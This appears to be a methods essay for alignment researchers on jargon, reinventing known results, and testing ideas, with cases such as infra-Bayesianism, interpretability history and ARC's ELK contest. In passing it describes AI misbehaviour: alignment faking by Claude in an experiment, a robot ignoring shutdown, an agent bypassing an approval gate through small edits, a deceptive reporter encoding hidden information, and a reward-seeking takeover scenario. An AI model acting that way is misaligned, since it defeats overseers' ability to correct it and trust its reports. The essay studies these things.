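Their addition concerns what the agent should do when it learns something. Imprecise probability has no single agreed rule for this (*Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, 2025). Kosoy and Appel wanted a rule that never makes an agent abandon a plan it was right to choose, and they illustrated the difficulty with a game.

The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two worlds it is in, and has no basis for putting odds on them. In the first world, it earns 1 for naming the side the coin shows and nothing otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever it says. If the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and nothing for saying "heads".

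Saying "tails" when the coin shows tails is clearly sensible, since it helps in the first world and does no harm in the second. The remaining choice is what to say if the coin shows heads. Before the toss, the average rewards are:

| Answer if the coin shows heads | First world | Second world | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent should therefore plan to say "tails". But if the coin shows heads and the agent considers only what can still happen, either answer earns 1 in one world and nothing in the other. The two answers then look equally good, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. It is leaving out the fact that, if the coin had shown tails, it would have earned more in the first world than in the second.

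Kosoy and Appel fixed this by attaching a number, or offset, to each member of the set. The offset is what the agent expected to earn in situations that didn't occur. Here it is 0.5 for the first world and 0.25 for the second, and an agent that adds these numbers to its remaining prospects will still say "tails". An "infradistribution" is, roughly, a set whose members have such offsets. According to *infra-Bayesianism*, a page on the mathematics wiki nLab, infradistributions generalise credal sets, which generalise probability distributions.

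### Putting the theory into standard terms

The introduction warned readers that they would have to learn "a tower of novel concepts" and couldn't do so in one sitting. The terms included "sa-measures", "infrakernels", "Murphy" (whatever picks the worst case for the agent) and the "Nirvana trick". The trick is for problems in which someone predicts the agent's behaviour. It gives the agent an enormous reward if it ever deviates from the prediction, so Murphy makes sure that the prediction is right.

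Some readers admired the work without being able to check it. In a comment on the introduction, one called it their favourite work of its kind from 2020 and added, "I say this without actually understanding it". One author wrote exercises that would let readers rebuild much of the theory, but reported getting little feedback, because giving useful feedback meant working through all of them.

Several people then tried to make the theory easier to understand. Filan (2021) interviewed Kosoy about it for a podcast. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a list of LessWrong posts about the theory, includes a March 2022 job advertisement for someone to help communicate it. A year later, another post offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory.

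*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, restated part of the theory as a version of a well-known problem. In the original problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines (the "arms") without knowing how well each one pays. The gambler's regret is the difference between the expected earnings from always playing the best machine and the actual earnings. A standard algorithm keeps the expected regret after N plays below 8√(KN ln N) + 3K, where K is the number of machines and each reward lies between −1 and 1. With ten machines and a million plays, that is at most about 0.09 per play, and this limit shrinks towards zero as the number of plays grows.

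In Kosoy's version, each machine has a credal set instead of fixed odds, and the gambler doesn't know the sets at the start. The thesis measures regret against the best worst-case payout. Equivalently, the gambler plays against an opponent who chooses the odds from the machine's set each time. Kosoy gives an algorithm for certain kinds of machines and proves an upper bound on its regret. A specialist in slot-machine problems can check that proof without learning what an infradistribution is.

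Brittany Gelb later wrote *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which teaches ordinary reinforcement learning and then generalises it. Kosoy and Appel's introduction now opens with a note advising newcomers to read Gelb instead, because the introduction's notation is obsolete. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares infra-Bayesianism directly with Levi's and Walley's theories, and gives the offset as the reason it isn't merely an application of credal sets.

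| In the original posts | In standard terms |
|---|---|
| A hypothesis that describes part of the world | A credal set |
| Murphy | The opponent in a zero-sum game |
| The value that the agent can count on | A lower expectation, or lower prevision |
| A measure with an offset | No counterpart in a credal set |

The first three rows are translations, but the offset and the theorems that Kosoy and Appel built on it were additions to credal sets. Decision theorists have long studied how agents that plan for the worst should respond to new information, so it would take a careful search of their work to be sure whether anyone had used a similar device before.

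The theory could be translated without losing its meaning because it consisted of definitions and proofs. But almost four years passed between the first post and the thesis, and during that time most people who might have found a mistake had to learn the theory's vocabulary before they could look for one.

### Words that everybody knows

Familiar words can mislead people too. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024) that terms such as "reward", "agent" and "optimal" suggest conclusions nobody has established. He drew on *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a 1970s memo in which the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked programmers for calling a program's main loop "understand". McDermott advised them to call it "G0034" and then see if they could convince anyone that it understood something.

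One of Turner's examples is "reward". In reinforcement learning, a model tries something and the training program calculates a number, the reward. If the number is high, the program changes the model so that it is more likely to do the same sort of thing again. Now consider this argument:

1. Training makes the model maximise reward.
2. A capable model will therefore want reward.
3. It may therefore try to take over the computer that calculates the reward.

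The second step sounds natural because people want rewards. If "reward" is replaced with "the number that determines how strongly training reinforces a behaviour", the first step means only that training reinforced whatever the model was doing when the number was high. The model might have learned to care about the number, about finishing its tasks, or about pleasing the people who check them, so anyone who thinks it will want the number has to give a reason.

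In the comments on *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner said that a well-known scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an AI system stages a coup, depends on the word "reward" in this way. Another commenter thought the scenario would work just as well if "reward" were replaced by a phrase about whatever led to reinforcement. Both were willing to test the argument by swapping the word for a plainer description, although they expected different results.

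Others thought Turner was focusing on the wrong thing. One preferred to criticise bad arguments as they appear and not assume that everyone who uses a suggestive word is confused. Another recommended asking for a typical example of what the speaker means, such as an AI system that wants to make as many left shoes as possible, and checking each step of the argument against it. A third worried that precise-sounding substitutes could make people think they understand things like agency when nobody does. Turner's own suggestions can be hard to understand. In *Danger of Suggestive Terminology*, a later version of the essay, one of his replacements for "optimal" is "artifact equilibrated under policy update operations".

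Turner also claimed that much of the case for AI accidents comes down to word games. Several commenters rejected this, and it doesn't follow from his examples, since a good argument can contain a badly chosen word. But his narrower point matters for outside checks, because if all of a researcher's colleagues hear "reward" and think of something desirable, they may all overlook the missing step.

### A group that stopped asking outsiders

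Groups can develop private frameworks too. Leverage Research began in 2011, and its members at first lived and worked together in a series of shared houses in Brooklyn and Oakland. They had many projects but were best known for trying to understand how people think in order to make them more capable. The original organisation broke up in 2019.

Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who knew several of Leverage Research's founders, wrote an account of the group's psychology research in 2021 and published it in 2022. The group's paper on its main theory, Connection Theory, had drawn a good deal of criticism. One critic wrote in 2012 that the evidence for the theory was weak and that the theory conflicted with much of what psychologists already knew. Kaufman believes this reception led the group to stop treating publication as a source of useful feedback. Its ideas and methods then moved further from everyone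 else's, until members felt that outsiders lacked the background to judge its work.

Comments by people who had worked there fit parts of this. One wrote that the work moved too fast for anyone not directly involved to keep up. Another wrote that the group had spent little time explaining its research early on, and that explaining it became harder as the group developed its own models and concepts.

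Many former members of Leverage believed they had made important discoveries about the mind. Kaufman read the Connection Theory paper and four later reports and found nothing to support this. He thought the most likely explanation was that they had made no discoveries on that scale and, without enough contact with outsiders, had been unable to tell. This is one person's reading of a small published record, and researchers can have other reasons for not writing up good work. People from Leverage read his account before publication and corrected some errors, but still disagreed with its conclusion.

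Kaufman and Leverage's founder agreed on a bet. Kaufman will donate $100 to a charity of the founder's choice if, by October 2032, a Leverage paper based mainly on research from before 2019 has at least 100 citations from people who never worked there. Otherwise, the founder will donate to a charity of Kaufman's choice. Citations are an imperfect measure, as the studies of jargon show, but neither side controls the result.

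One commenter defended researchers who rarely publish. The commenter argued that when people have to report often, they choose projects that give them something to report and learn to look for ideas the community will like. Exploring far from existing work means building on one's own ideas before anyone else has approved them. The commenter believed that publishing often would make their own research less effective, and estimated about a 10% chance that this belief was a delusion.

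The reply was that researchers need different audiences at different intervals. For a typical researcher in an area where mistakes are slow to show themselves, it suggested:

- talking every week to close colleagues, an adviser or a manager, who know the work well
- talking every three months to more distant colleagues, who know some of it
- presenting the work once a year to people who know little about it, including the general public

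The person who suggested this believed that Leverage had put a lot of effort into the first kind of conversation and mainly lacked the third. The other commenter roughly agreed, but wanted to separate feedback that improves research from the reports researchers write to get paid and respected.

A solo researcher may have the opposite problem from Leverage. If she posts one long document online each year, she meets the yearly target but misses the weekly one, so strangers may be the first people to see a year's worth of new terms.

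### Restating the claim without the new words

Some new terms are useful. Despite her findings on jargon, Shulman told Kornei that it makes sense for concepts to become more refined as ideas do, and that specialised language can save time and convey meaning precisely. "Credal set" was once an unfamiliar term too. It would have been hard to debate Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many different minds would arrive at the same concepts, if people had needed to spell it out every time.

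To test whether a framework justifies its new vocabulary, its author can replace each coined term in the main claim with its definition until a researcher in a neighbouring field would know every word. The resulting claim should still contain a prediction that could turn out wrong or a theorem that someone could check.

The claim "Oversight cannot make a frozen model safe" holds up poorly when its terms are spelled out. A frozen model is one that retraining can't change, so if oversight means retraining, the claim is true by definition. If oversight includes shutting the model down or limiting what it can do, the claim no longer follows. The researcher's original hunch, "The longer a model trains on one task, the more training it needs to learn a second", is much better because it contains no new words and she could test it on her home computer.

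At least the part of infra-Bayesianism in Kosoy's thesis can be stated without private vocabulary. There is a proof that, for certain kinds of slot machines, a gambler who can't know the exact odds can still learn to do almost as well as the best worst-case payout allows.

A claim that passes may still be false, but someone else can now look for the mistake. An early idea may also fail because its author can't yet define it properly, even if the intuition is sound. For such ideas, a worked example of the kind Turner's commenter recommended may be more useful than a definition.

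Authors may also be too generous when they restate their own claims, as participants in Trouche and colleagues' experiments were with their own arguments. It is safer to have someone else write the plain version and ask the author whether it is right. If the author keeps saying that the restatement misses the point but can't give an accurate one, the framework is probably the problem.

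## Reinventing known results and known failures

Reinvention means unknowingly arriving at a result, or a failed idea, that is already in the literature. For example, a researcher who finally puts her framework into standard terms may discover that someone published it decades ago.

A solo researcher who spends four months proving a theorem published in 1974 has lost most of that time, but the theorem is still true and she can safely build on it. She probably understands it better than someone who read it in a textbook.

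A researcher who rediscovers a failed idea can waste years on it, because someone who has never heard of the idea has usually never heard of the refutation either. Her early results may look promising, as earlier researchers' results did. Failures are also harder to look up than successes, since researchers often drop an idea that didn't work without writing about it.

### The same first ideas

In his 2022 post about newcomers, Wentworth argued that funding many of them doesn't amount to making many unrelated bets, because most start with the same few ideas. He was answering people who wondered why funders didn't pay almost everyone who wanted to try alignment research. They had in mind hits-based funding, where funders make many unrelated bets because nobody can tell in advance who will succeed.

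He guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of "train an AI to help with aligning AI", such as training one model to interpret another or to find problems in another model's plans. People who know less about the standard arguments tend to suggest training on human feedback, or fixing problems one at a time until none are left. Those with a more theoretical background tend to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out what people want by watching them.

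Duplicated ideas reduce a funder's chance of backing one that works. Suppose a funder supports 100 newcomers, each with an idea that has a 2% chance of working. If all the ideas are different and succeed or fail independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one works. If 75 of the newcomers share one idea that works for all of them or none, the funder is backing only 26 different ideas, and the chance drops to 41%.

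Wentworth also had the impression that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first idea to plausibly useful work. He thought they could go faster by looking for problems in their own plans, for example with the builder-breaker method, in which one person proposes a plan and another describes a case where it fails. He guessed that a summer of such exercises at MATS had saved the typical participant about three years.

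He described the data behind the five-year figure as "very limited", and the post contains no counts. He decided what was plausibly useful himself, and he had trained the participants whose progress he was judging. The post is good evidence that an experienced mentor kept hearing the same proposals, but the 75% and five-year figures are only his impressions.

A commenter, Yitz, argued that a flawed first idea isn't a reason to refuse somebody money, since people who can work full-time probably get past it sooner. Wentworth replied that he wanted funders to pay newcomers specifically to get past their first ideas, rather than hope this would happen as a side effect of their research.

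### Bad ideas or big topics?

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, disagreed that the proposals to have AI help with alignment were bad and called them reasonable research directions. Nobody yet knew how to make any of them work, and he thought the newcomers' mistake was to present an entire research topic as a solution to alignment. Conversations at a conference helped Nicholas Kross, a newcomer to the field, see that his own research ideas were really research topics.

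Large AI companies have since worked extensively on these topics. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations of individual neurons in an older model. It also promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team that would try to build an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI broke up that team the following year, but around the same time it published research on a model trained to point out mistakes in code.

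This supports Hubinger's view that the topics deserve research, though it doesn't show that AI will solve alignment. A solo researcher who started with these topics in 2022 risked spending a year on a proposal that experienced people had stopped discussing, while the risk now is that a company with thousands of times more computing power has already tried her idea.

Another commenter, moridinamael, worried that people abandon ideas because nobody can guarantee that they will work. Wentworth answered that an objection such as "your plan fails in case X" usually stands for a class of failures. He said newcomers often reply that X is unlikely, when they should ask what else would defeat the plan in the same way. Quintin Pope thought the field dismisses ideas too quickly. For example, he had never seen a clear explanation of why rewarding an AI system for making someone smile is bound to fail,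 although he agreed that it is probably a terrible idea.

A newcomer needs to learn why an idea failed, not only that it failed. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest neural networks, which have a single layer of adjustable connections, can't compute certain basic functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Many researchers took this as a reason to give up on neural networks altogether. But the proof didn't apply to networks with more layers, the kind used in today's AI systems.

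### Inverse reinforcement learning

Wentworth's own first idea was a variant of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published in 2016. He worked out his variant in notes from about 2016 or 2017.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward that programmers supply. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes somebody's behaviour and works out which reward would explain it. This is attractive for alignment because nobody has to write down everything that people value.

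Suppose a household robot doesn't know whether Ann prefers coffee or tea, and thinks both equally likely. It assumes that people choose the drink they prefer 90% of the time. One morning Ann makes coffee. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she prefers coffee is now

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 90%.

If she makes coffee on the next two mornings as well, the robot will be 99.9% sure.

In the cooperative version, Ann and the robot play a game in which both earn the same reward, but only Ann knows what the reward depends on. The robot therefore tries to get Ann what she likes and doesn't start pursuing coffee for itself. This gives Ann a reason to teach the robot. The robot has a reason to ask her when it is unsure and to let her switch it off, because if she reaches for the switch, that is evidence that it is doing something she dislikes.

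One major difficulty is that the robot's assumptions about Ann may be wrong. If she had run out of tea that week, her behaviour would be no evidence of her taste, but the robot would still be 99.9% sure that she prefers coffee. Watching her for longer would only make it more confident. People also act out of habit or by mistake, and the same behaviour can fit many combinations of preferences and mistakes. Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, constructed examples in which a robot with wrong assumptions is so confident about what its operator wants that it ignores an order to shut down.

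Someone working at home could think of the coffee example in an afternoon and spend the next year elaborating on it. If she doesn't know that her idea has a name, she won't find Carey's examples, and she may think the off switch is the best part of her theory.

### Reinvention in interpretability

Groups also reinvent existing work. Mechanistic interpretability is an attempt to reverse engineer the computations inside a neural network, and many of its researchers came from the AI safety community.

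In 2023, Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, argued that the AI safety community had been reinventing, renaming and repeating interpretability work done elsewhere. He had often heard its members advise junior researchers to start projects and not worry much about reading the literature. An interpretability survey he co-wrote had 21 subsections on different lines of research, and the safety community's work made up a significant part of only four.

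His most detailed example concerns neurons that respond to several unrelated things. A neuron in an image model might respond to both cats and cars, which makes it hard to tell what it does. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues called such neurons "polysemantic" and suggested that they result from "superposition", in which a network spreads a feature across many neurons. But other machine-learning researchers had been studying much the same problem since at least 2012 under the name "entanglement". Casper acknowledged that the 2020 article mentioned their research, though only in passing and without citing any of it.

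As with "goal inertia", a search for the new word would miss methods described with the old one. Safety researchers later reduced the problem by making neurons in the same layer compete with one another. Casper pointed out that AlexNet, a famous image model from 2012, had already used a form of this competition.

One reader replied that different groups often study the same thing in different terms, and that starting from scratch can help a field. The reader also thought that people publish on the same topic far more often than they repeat each other's technical work, and wanted Casper to name a result that somebody had wrongly claimed as new. Another reader thought he was stretching the word "reinventing". Casper answered that the two vocabularies had confused him, and that the research on entanglement had produced useful methods that the safety community's work had not.

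*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes cases in which earlier work was overlooked. One involves activation patching, in which a researcher copies part of a network's internal activity from one input to another to see whether the output changes. A popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited a 2022 paper with the technique, but two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

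Saphra and Wiegreffe's history of probing is more worrying, because it involves a known failure. A probe is a small program trained to read some piece of information, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's internal activity. A probe's success alone doesn't show that the network represents nouns. Researchers found that without careful experimental design, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from those of trained networks. By 2019, others had proposed better baselines and limits on what a probe could learn. Saphra and Wiegreffe think many of the old criticisms also apply to newer methods in mechanistic interpretability, including the lack of evidence that the network uses the information these methods find. A newcomer who knew about probes but not about the criticisms could easily make the same mistake.

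Researchers can repeat earlier work without being careless. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, mechanistic interpretability began with image models, where its goals were new. When its researchers switched to language models in 2021, they entered an area that language researchers had studied since about 2016. Until mid-2023, the newcomers mostly published on blogs and forums that many of the language researchers didn't know about. Popular tutorials started their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022, so the next newcomers missed the earlier work too.

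Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from the older community, and some of their evidence is its members' complaints on social media. But they credit the newer community with much of the field's energy and popularity, and with discoveries that went beyond earlier work. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, reports the newer community's defence that its detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. This could be true even if some of the tools were old.

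The two sides now have more contact. Casper co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. A solo researcher may have to wait much longer for a correction. Mechanistic interpretability was popular enough to annoy the people whose work its researchers had overlooked. Specialists in another field are unlikely to come across a post with 21 readers.

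### The case for moving fast

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* treats reinvention in interpretability as part of a larger problem. Many AI safety researchers work, live and socialise with one another, share the same few funders and publish outside academic journals. Transformer argues that ideas in such a community don't get enough scrutiny. Its own main funder is also one of the largest funders of AI safety.

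The article also describes a team of researchers who warned that studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, could repeat the mistakes of research on ape language. In the 1970s, several groups reported that apes had learned to use signs as a language. Herbert Terrace, who had led one of these projects, later reviewed videos of his chimpanzee and found that it was often copying its trainers. The team worried that safety researchers who already expect AI systems to go rogue might likewise read too much into what they see. The team still took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted more careful experiments.

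Several people interviewed by Transformer defended the community's speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who by then ran the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Peer review can also be poor, because reviewers are unpaid and some have ChatGPT do the reviewing. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, said it was much easier to work with people he already knew than to vet strangers.

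These are good reasons not to wait for a journal, but they don't justify skipping a search for earlier work. The search might take a few days and can save far more time than that.

### Tai's model

Peer review can miss reinvention too. In 1994, the nutrition researcher Mary Tai published a paper in *Diabetes Care* on how to calculate the area under a curve, which doctors use to summarise how someone's blood sugar changes after a sugary drink. She divided the area into strips and added up their areas, a method she called "Tai's model".

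This is the trapezoidal rule, which students learn in introductory calculus. If two neighbouring readings are y₁ and y₂, taken at times t₁ and t₂, the area of the strip between them is

(t₂ − t₁) × (y₁ + y₂) / 2.

Suppose a patient's blood sugar is 5 at the start, 9 after 30 minutes, 7 after an hour and 5 after two hours. The strips under the curve between readings have areas of 210, 240 and 360, for a total of 810. Tai divided each strip into a rectangle and a triangle, with areas of 150 and 60 in the first strip. This gives the same answer as the trapezoidal rule, which Babylonian astronomers used before 50 BCE.

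Several scholars wrote to the journal to point this out. A blog post by Price (2010) quotes one who called the model "nothing but a simple geometrical formula". *Medical researcher discovers integration, gets 75 citations*, an online discussion, quotes Tai's published reply at length. Tai explained that she had worked out the method during a session with her statistical adviser, and that colleagues began using it and called it "Tai's formula". They couldn't cite an unpublished method, so she submitted it to a journal at their request. She said she had never thought of it as a great discovery.

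Tai was not working alone, and many people could have stopped her. *rediscovery of calculus in 1994 what should have happened to that paper*, a question on a website for academics, lists her colleagues, the journal's referees and a Yale professor of electrical engineering whom the paper thanks for "his expert review". The professor must have known calculus, so knowing the neighbouring field isn't always enough to spot a rediscovery. He may have checked only whether the method was correct, which it was. The referees knew about diabetes, but apparently none of them recognised the method or asked a mathematician whether it was new.

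The correction received less attention than the paper. A reader of another blog post, *you can be a hero with a simple idea* (2010), repeated figures from other online comments that Tai's paper had 137 citations and the letter identifying her formula as the trapezoidal rule had three. Some researchers still use her name for the method. The 2024 study *The relationship between heart rate variability and glucose clearance* used "Tai's Mathematical Model" because it works when the readings are unevenly spaced.

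Since the trapezoidal rule works, patients came to no harm, and Tai's colleagues gained a useful method. *You can be a hero with a simple idea* argues that carrying a commonplace idea into a new field can be very valuable. But the same colleagues and referees might also have approved a method that mathematicians had rejected long ago. An alignment post about economics or control theory runs a similar risk when its readers know neither field.

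### Finding earlier work under another name

Since a search for your own terms will probably miss earlier work, search for the structure of the problem instead:

1. Describe the problem without any of your own terms, and without mentioning AI. Say who is involved, what each of them knows, what they want and what makes the problem hard.
2. List other fields in which people face the same difficulty.
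3. Find a textbook or survey in each field and learn what its authors call the problem. Search for that name together with words such as "limitations", "impossibility" and "counterexample", so that you find the failures too.
4. Send a specialist in each field the short description. Ask what they would call the problem and what usually goes wrong with your solution.

A language model can help with the second step, but you have to open every source it suggests, because some may not exist.

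Suppose a researcher comes up with a method she calls "sparse scrutiny". An AI system writes thousands of files of code, and people have time to inspect only 5% of them. She proposes choosing the files at random and giving the system a large penalty whenever an inspector finds that it has cut corners. She searches for "sparse scrutiny" and finds nothing, so she thinks the idea is new.

Stated without her terminology, the problem is that one party does work that another can only partly inspect, and the first party gains by cutting corners. Tax offices have this problem, as do factories that test a sample of their products and countries that inspect one another's weapons. She writes to an economist, a quality-control statistician and an arms control specialist.

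The economist recognises the proposal at once. If cutting corners gains the system 1 and being caught carries a penalty of F, cheating loses more than it gains on average when the chance of being caught, multiplied by F, is more than 1. If inspectors check 5% of the files, F has to be more than 20. Gary Becker published a similar analysis of crime and punishment in 1968. The economist also knows that the scheme can fail because there may be no penalty that large, inspectors miss things, and people put their effort into whatever the inspectors measure.

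The statistician adds that if ten files contain a dangerous flaw, there is about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that the inspectors won't look at any of them. A penalty afterwards may be no use against a flaw that does its damage the first time the code runs. The arms-control specialist suggests searching for "inspection games", mathematical models of an inspector and someone who may be breaking the rules.

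After a week of emails and reading, the researcher has given up her theory and found a better question. Taxpayers know about fines and can decide to avoid them, whereas penalties in training change a model's behaviour directly. She can test whether penalising a small model for the flaws inspectors find makes it more careful everywhere, or only in the kinds of file they tend to inspect. She should check whether anyone has already done this, but economists' work on taxes is unlikely to have answered it.

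Specialists can be wrong about whether two problems match. If an economist says "this is just Becker", the researcher should ask which of Becker's assumptions her problem would have to satisfy for his result to apply. If nobody recognises the problem, that is only weak evidence that it is new, since she may have left an important feature out of her description or asked the wrong people.

### When rediscovery is good news

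Finding that somebody else had the same idea can also be encouraging. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently published definitions of computability. Church used rules for rewriting formulas, and Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Turing then showed that the two definitions cover the same functions. The agreement between two such different definitions gave people good reason to think that the concept was sound.

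A rediscovery is stronger evidence for an idea when it was more independent and when people would have been less likely to think of the idea if it were wrong. Suppose any group working on a problem has a 50% chance of arriving at an idea if the idea is sound and a 10% chance if it isn't. Each independent group that arrives at it then multiplies the odds that it is sound by five. If the odds were 1 to 10 at the start, three such groups raise the chance that the idea is sound to about 93%. If all three learned it from the same textbook, they count as roughly one group, and the chance is only about 33%.

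Some wrong ideas are as easy to think of as right ones. When they are, rediscovering an idea is no evidence that it is right, however many people do it. So the agreement among Wentworth's newcomers does little to show that their proposals would work. Most of them had similar training in machine learning, and people with that training would think first of using a model to solve a problem.

Different groups noticed that networks mix several concepts in the same neurons, which they called "superposition" or "entanglement". Their agreement is a reason to think that the mixing is real and not a quirk of one group's methods. But Olah and colleagues already knew of the research on entanglement in 2020, so the two groups were not fully independent. The agreement is also much better evidence about the problem than about any particular way of solving it.

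## Ideas that are never tested and become untestable

Even when several groups agree that a problem is real, a researcher still has to test whether her solution works. She can run an experiment, prove a theorem or ask somebody to argue against it.

### Experiment, proof and argument

Suppose she proposes that an AI system should ask a person for permission before doing anything irreversible, such as deleting a company's records.

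Suppose a solo researcher gives a model 200 tasks on a practice computer, and it asks for permission every time it should. This is good evidence about that model and that kind of task, but it doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that failed to ask in 1.5% of tasks would still have about a 5% chance of showing no failures in 200. She also can't assume that a more capable model would behave the same way.

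She designs a gate between the model and everything it controls. The gate blocks a list of irreversible actions until a person approves them. She can prove that no listed action gets through without approval, however capable the model is, and a program can check the proof. But the theorem covers only the listed actions, and she has no proof that the list is complete.

She then shows the design to a colleague, who takes ten minutes to find a serious flaw without running anything: the model could overwrite the records one line at a time, using small edits that aren't on the list. Such an argument can show that a plan fails in some possible case, but usually not how often that case would occur. If the colleague had found nothing, the researcher would have learned little, unless the colleague had a good record of finding flaws in similar plans.

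### Research that only argument can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some work, they only need to see whether a number went up, such as a model's score on a test. For what he calls normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes or whether the mathematics is right. For conceptual research, they can't rely mainly on experiments or formal methods, so they have to judge the work by thinking and arguing about it, without first seeing the answer. His examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates.

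Carlsmith uses "conceptual" more narrowly than most people do. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance in the everyday sense, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

He thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science but a much weaker one with conceptual research, where disagreements are widespread and hard to resolve. Philosophers often agree on which papers are good even when they disagree about the answers, but he doesn't find this very reassuring. He worries about whether people could judge alignment research produced by AI systems, and a funder reading a solo researcher's theory has much the same difficulty.

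Carlsmith suggests that researchers plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether help from an AI system improves their judgement. A solo researcher could try a simpler version on her own readers by planting a mistake in a draft. If a friend praises the draft without noticing the mistake, she knows not to rely on that praise for the rest of the draft.

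Some conceptual questions can later be tested by experiment. For years, researchers could only argue about whether a model might pretend to have the goals its trainers wanted. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues ran an experiment in which Claude, a model made by Anthropic, did this. A claim can therefore go untested for the good reason that nobody has yet built the kind of system it describes. It is a more serious problem if the claim's author couldn't say what to look for even after somebody had built one.

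### The builder and the breaker

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, used the builder-breaker method on a problem that nobody could test properly yet. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) wanted a way to make a model report what it has learned even when people can't tell whether the report is true.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the camera will show after each of many plans, then carries out a plan whose video people would like. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake. The video would look fine, but if the system predicted it correctly, it must have taken the fake into account. The paper's goal is to add a "reporter", a part of the system that would honestly answer questions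 such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The builder and the breaker then took turns:

1. **Proposal.** Train the reporter on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also be honest in complicated ones.
2. **Break.** The reporter could learn to give the answer that a person watching the video would believe. In simple cases this is also the true answer, so training can't tell this reporter from an honest one. When a fake diamond fools people, the reporter will tell them that the real one is safe.
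3. **Repair.** Have a person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator knows what really happened and can supply the right answers. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws. The operator exploits flaw 9, while a watcher thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the watcher now gets the answer wrong in training.
4. **Next break.** The reporter could copy an ideal watcher who checks all 100 flaws. It would then do as well in training as an honest reporter. But the system might one day tamper with the camera using physics that nobody knows, and even the ideal watcher would miss that.

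The builder could then suggest that AI assistants teach people the missing physics. The breaker replied that training a model might be a much more efficient way to acquire this knowledge than anything resembling science, so people might still not catch up with the system in the vault.

The breaker's case must be possible but doesn't have to be likely. The breaker must also argue that the model understood the question, gave a clearly wrong answer and had the information to give the right one. The builder can ask for more detail and try to show that the case contradicts itself. Either side may leave steps vague to save time, but should be able to make any step precise if the other asks.

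Christiano and colleagues chose such a strict standard because they feared that a method that works on today's models might suddenly fail on far more capable ones, with no time left to find another. Simplified cases also let them reject a bad plan without waiting for an experiment. But they may also discard plans that would work most of the time. A plan that survives has only been shown to work on paper, and they meant to start testing it in practice at that point.

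Someone working alone has to both propose ideas and criticize them, and people are poor critics of their own arguments. Wentworth thinks looking for problems in your own plan only works if you aren't too attached to it. He finds it helps to have a second or third idea ready, because then you know you will have something to move on to.

### What happened when strangers played

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited anyone to propose a strategy for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the counterexamples the center had found so far and offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that would force it to come up with a new one. Entrants could also win money for describing a new way in which their own proposal failed. If they emailed a rough outline, the organisers would try to tell them whether they were on the right track.

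The first round of the Alignment Research Center's ELK contest drew 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end, the contest had received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* announced 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total.

The organisers grouped about 90% of the submissions, or roughly 177, into a few families by the counterexamples that defeated them, but didn't publish a count for each counterexample. Most submissions explored approaches the organisers had already considered, and the organisers admitted they had underestimated how similar the proposals would be.

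The winning ideas overlapped too. Of the 29 winning entries from individuals and teams, 16 were versions of the same idea, rewarding the reporter when its answers are useful to a second AI system. Some of those 16 came from established researchers, so beginners aren't the only people who converge on the same idea.

The idea sounds promising because a true account of what happened in the vault should help the second system more than a human watcher's mistaken beliefs would. But a dishonest reporter could hide information in its wording. It might write "the diamond is safe" when one thing has happened and "the diamond's safe" when another has, and people wouldn't notice. Some entrants prevented this by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. The organisers replied that the reporter could still hide information in its answers to questions people can't check,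 such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. They awarded prizes to proposals that only this counterexample could defeat, because it needed a more pessimistic assumption.

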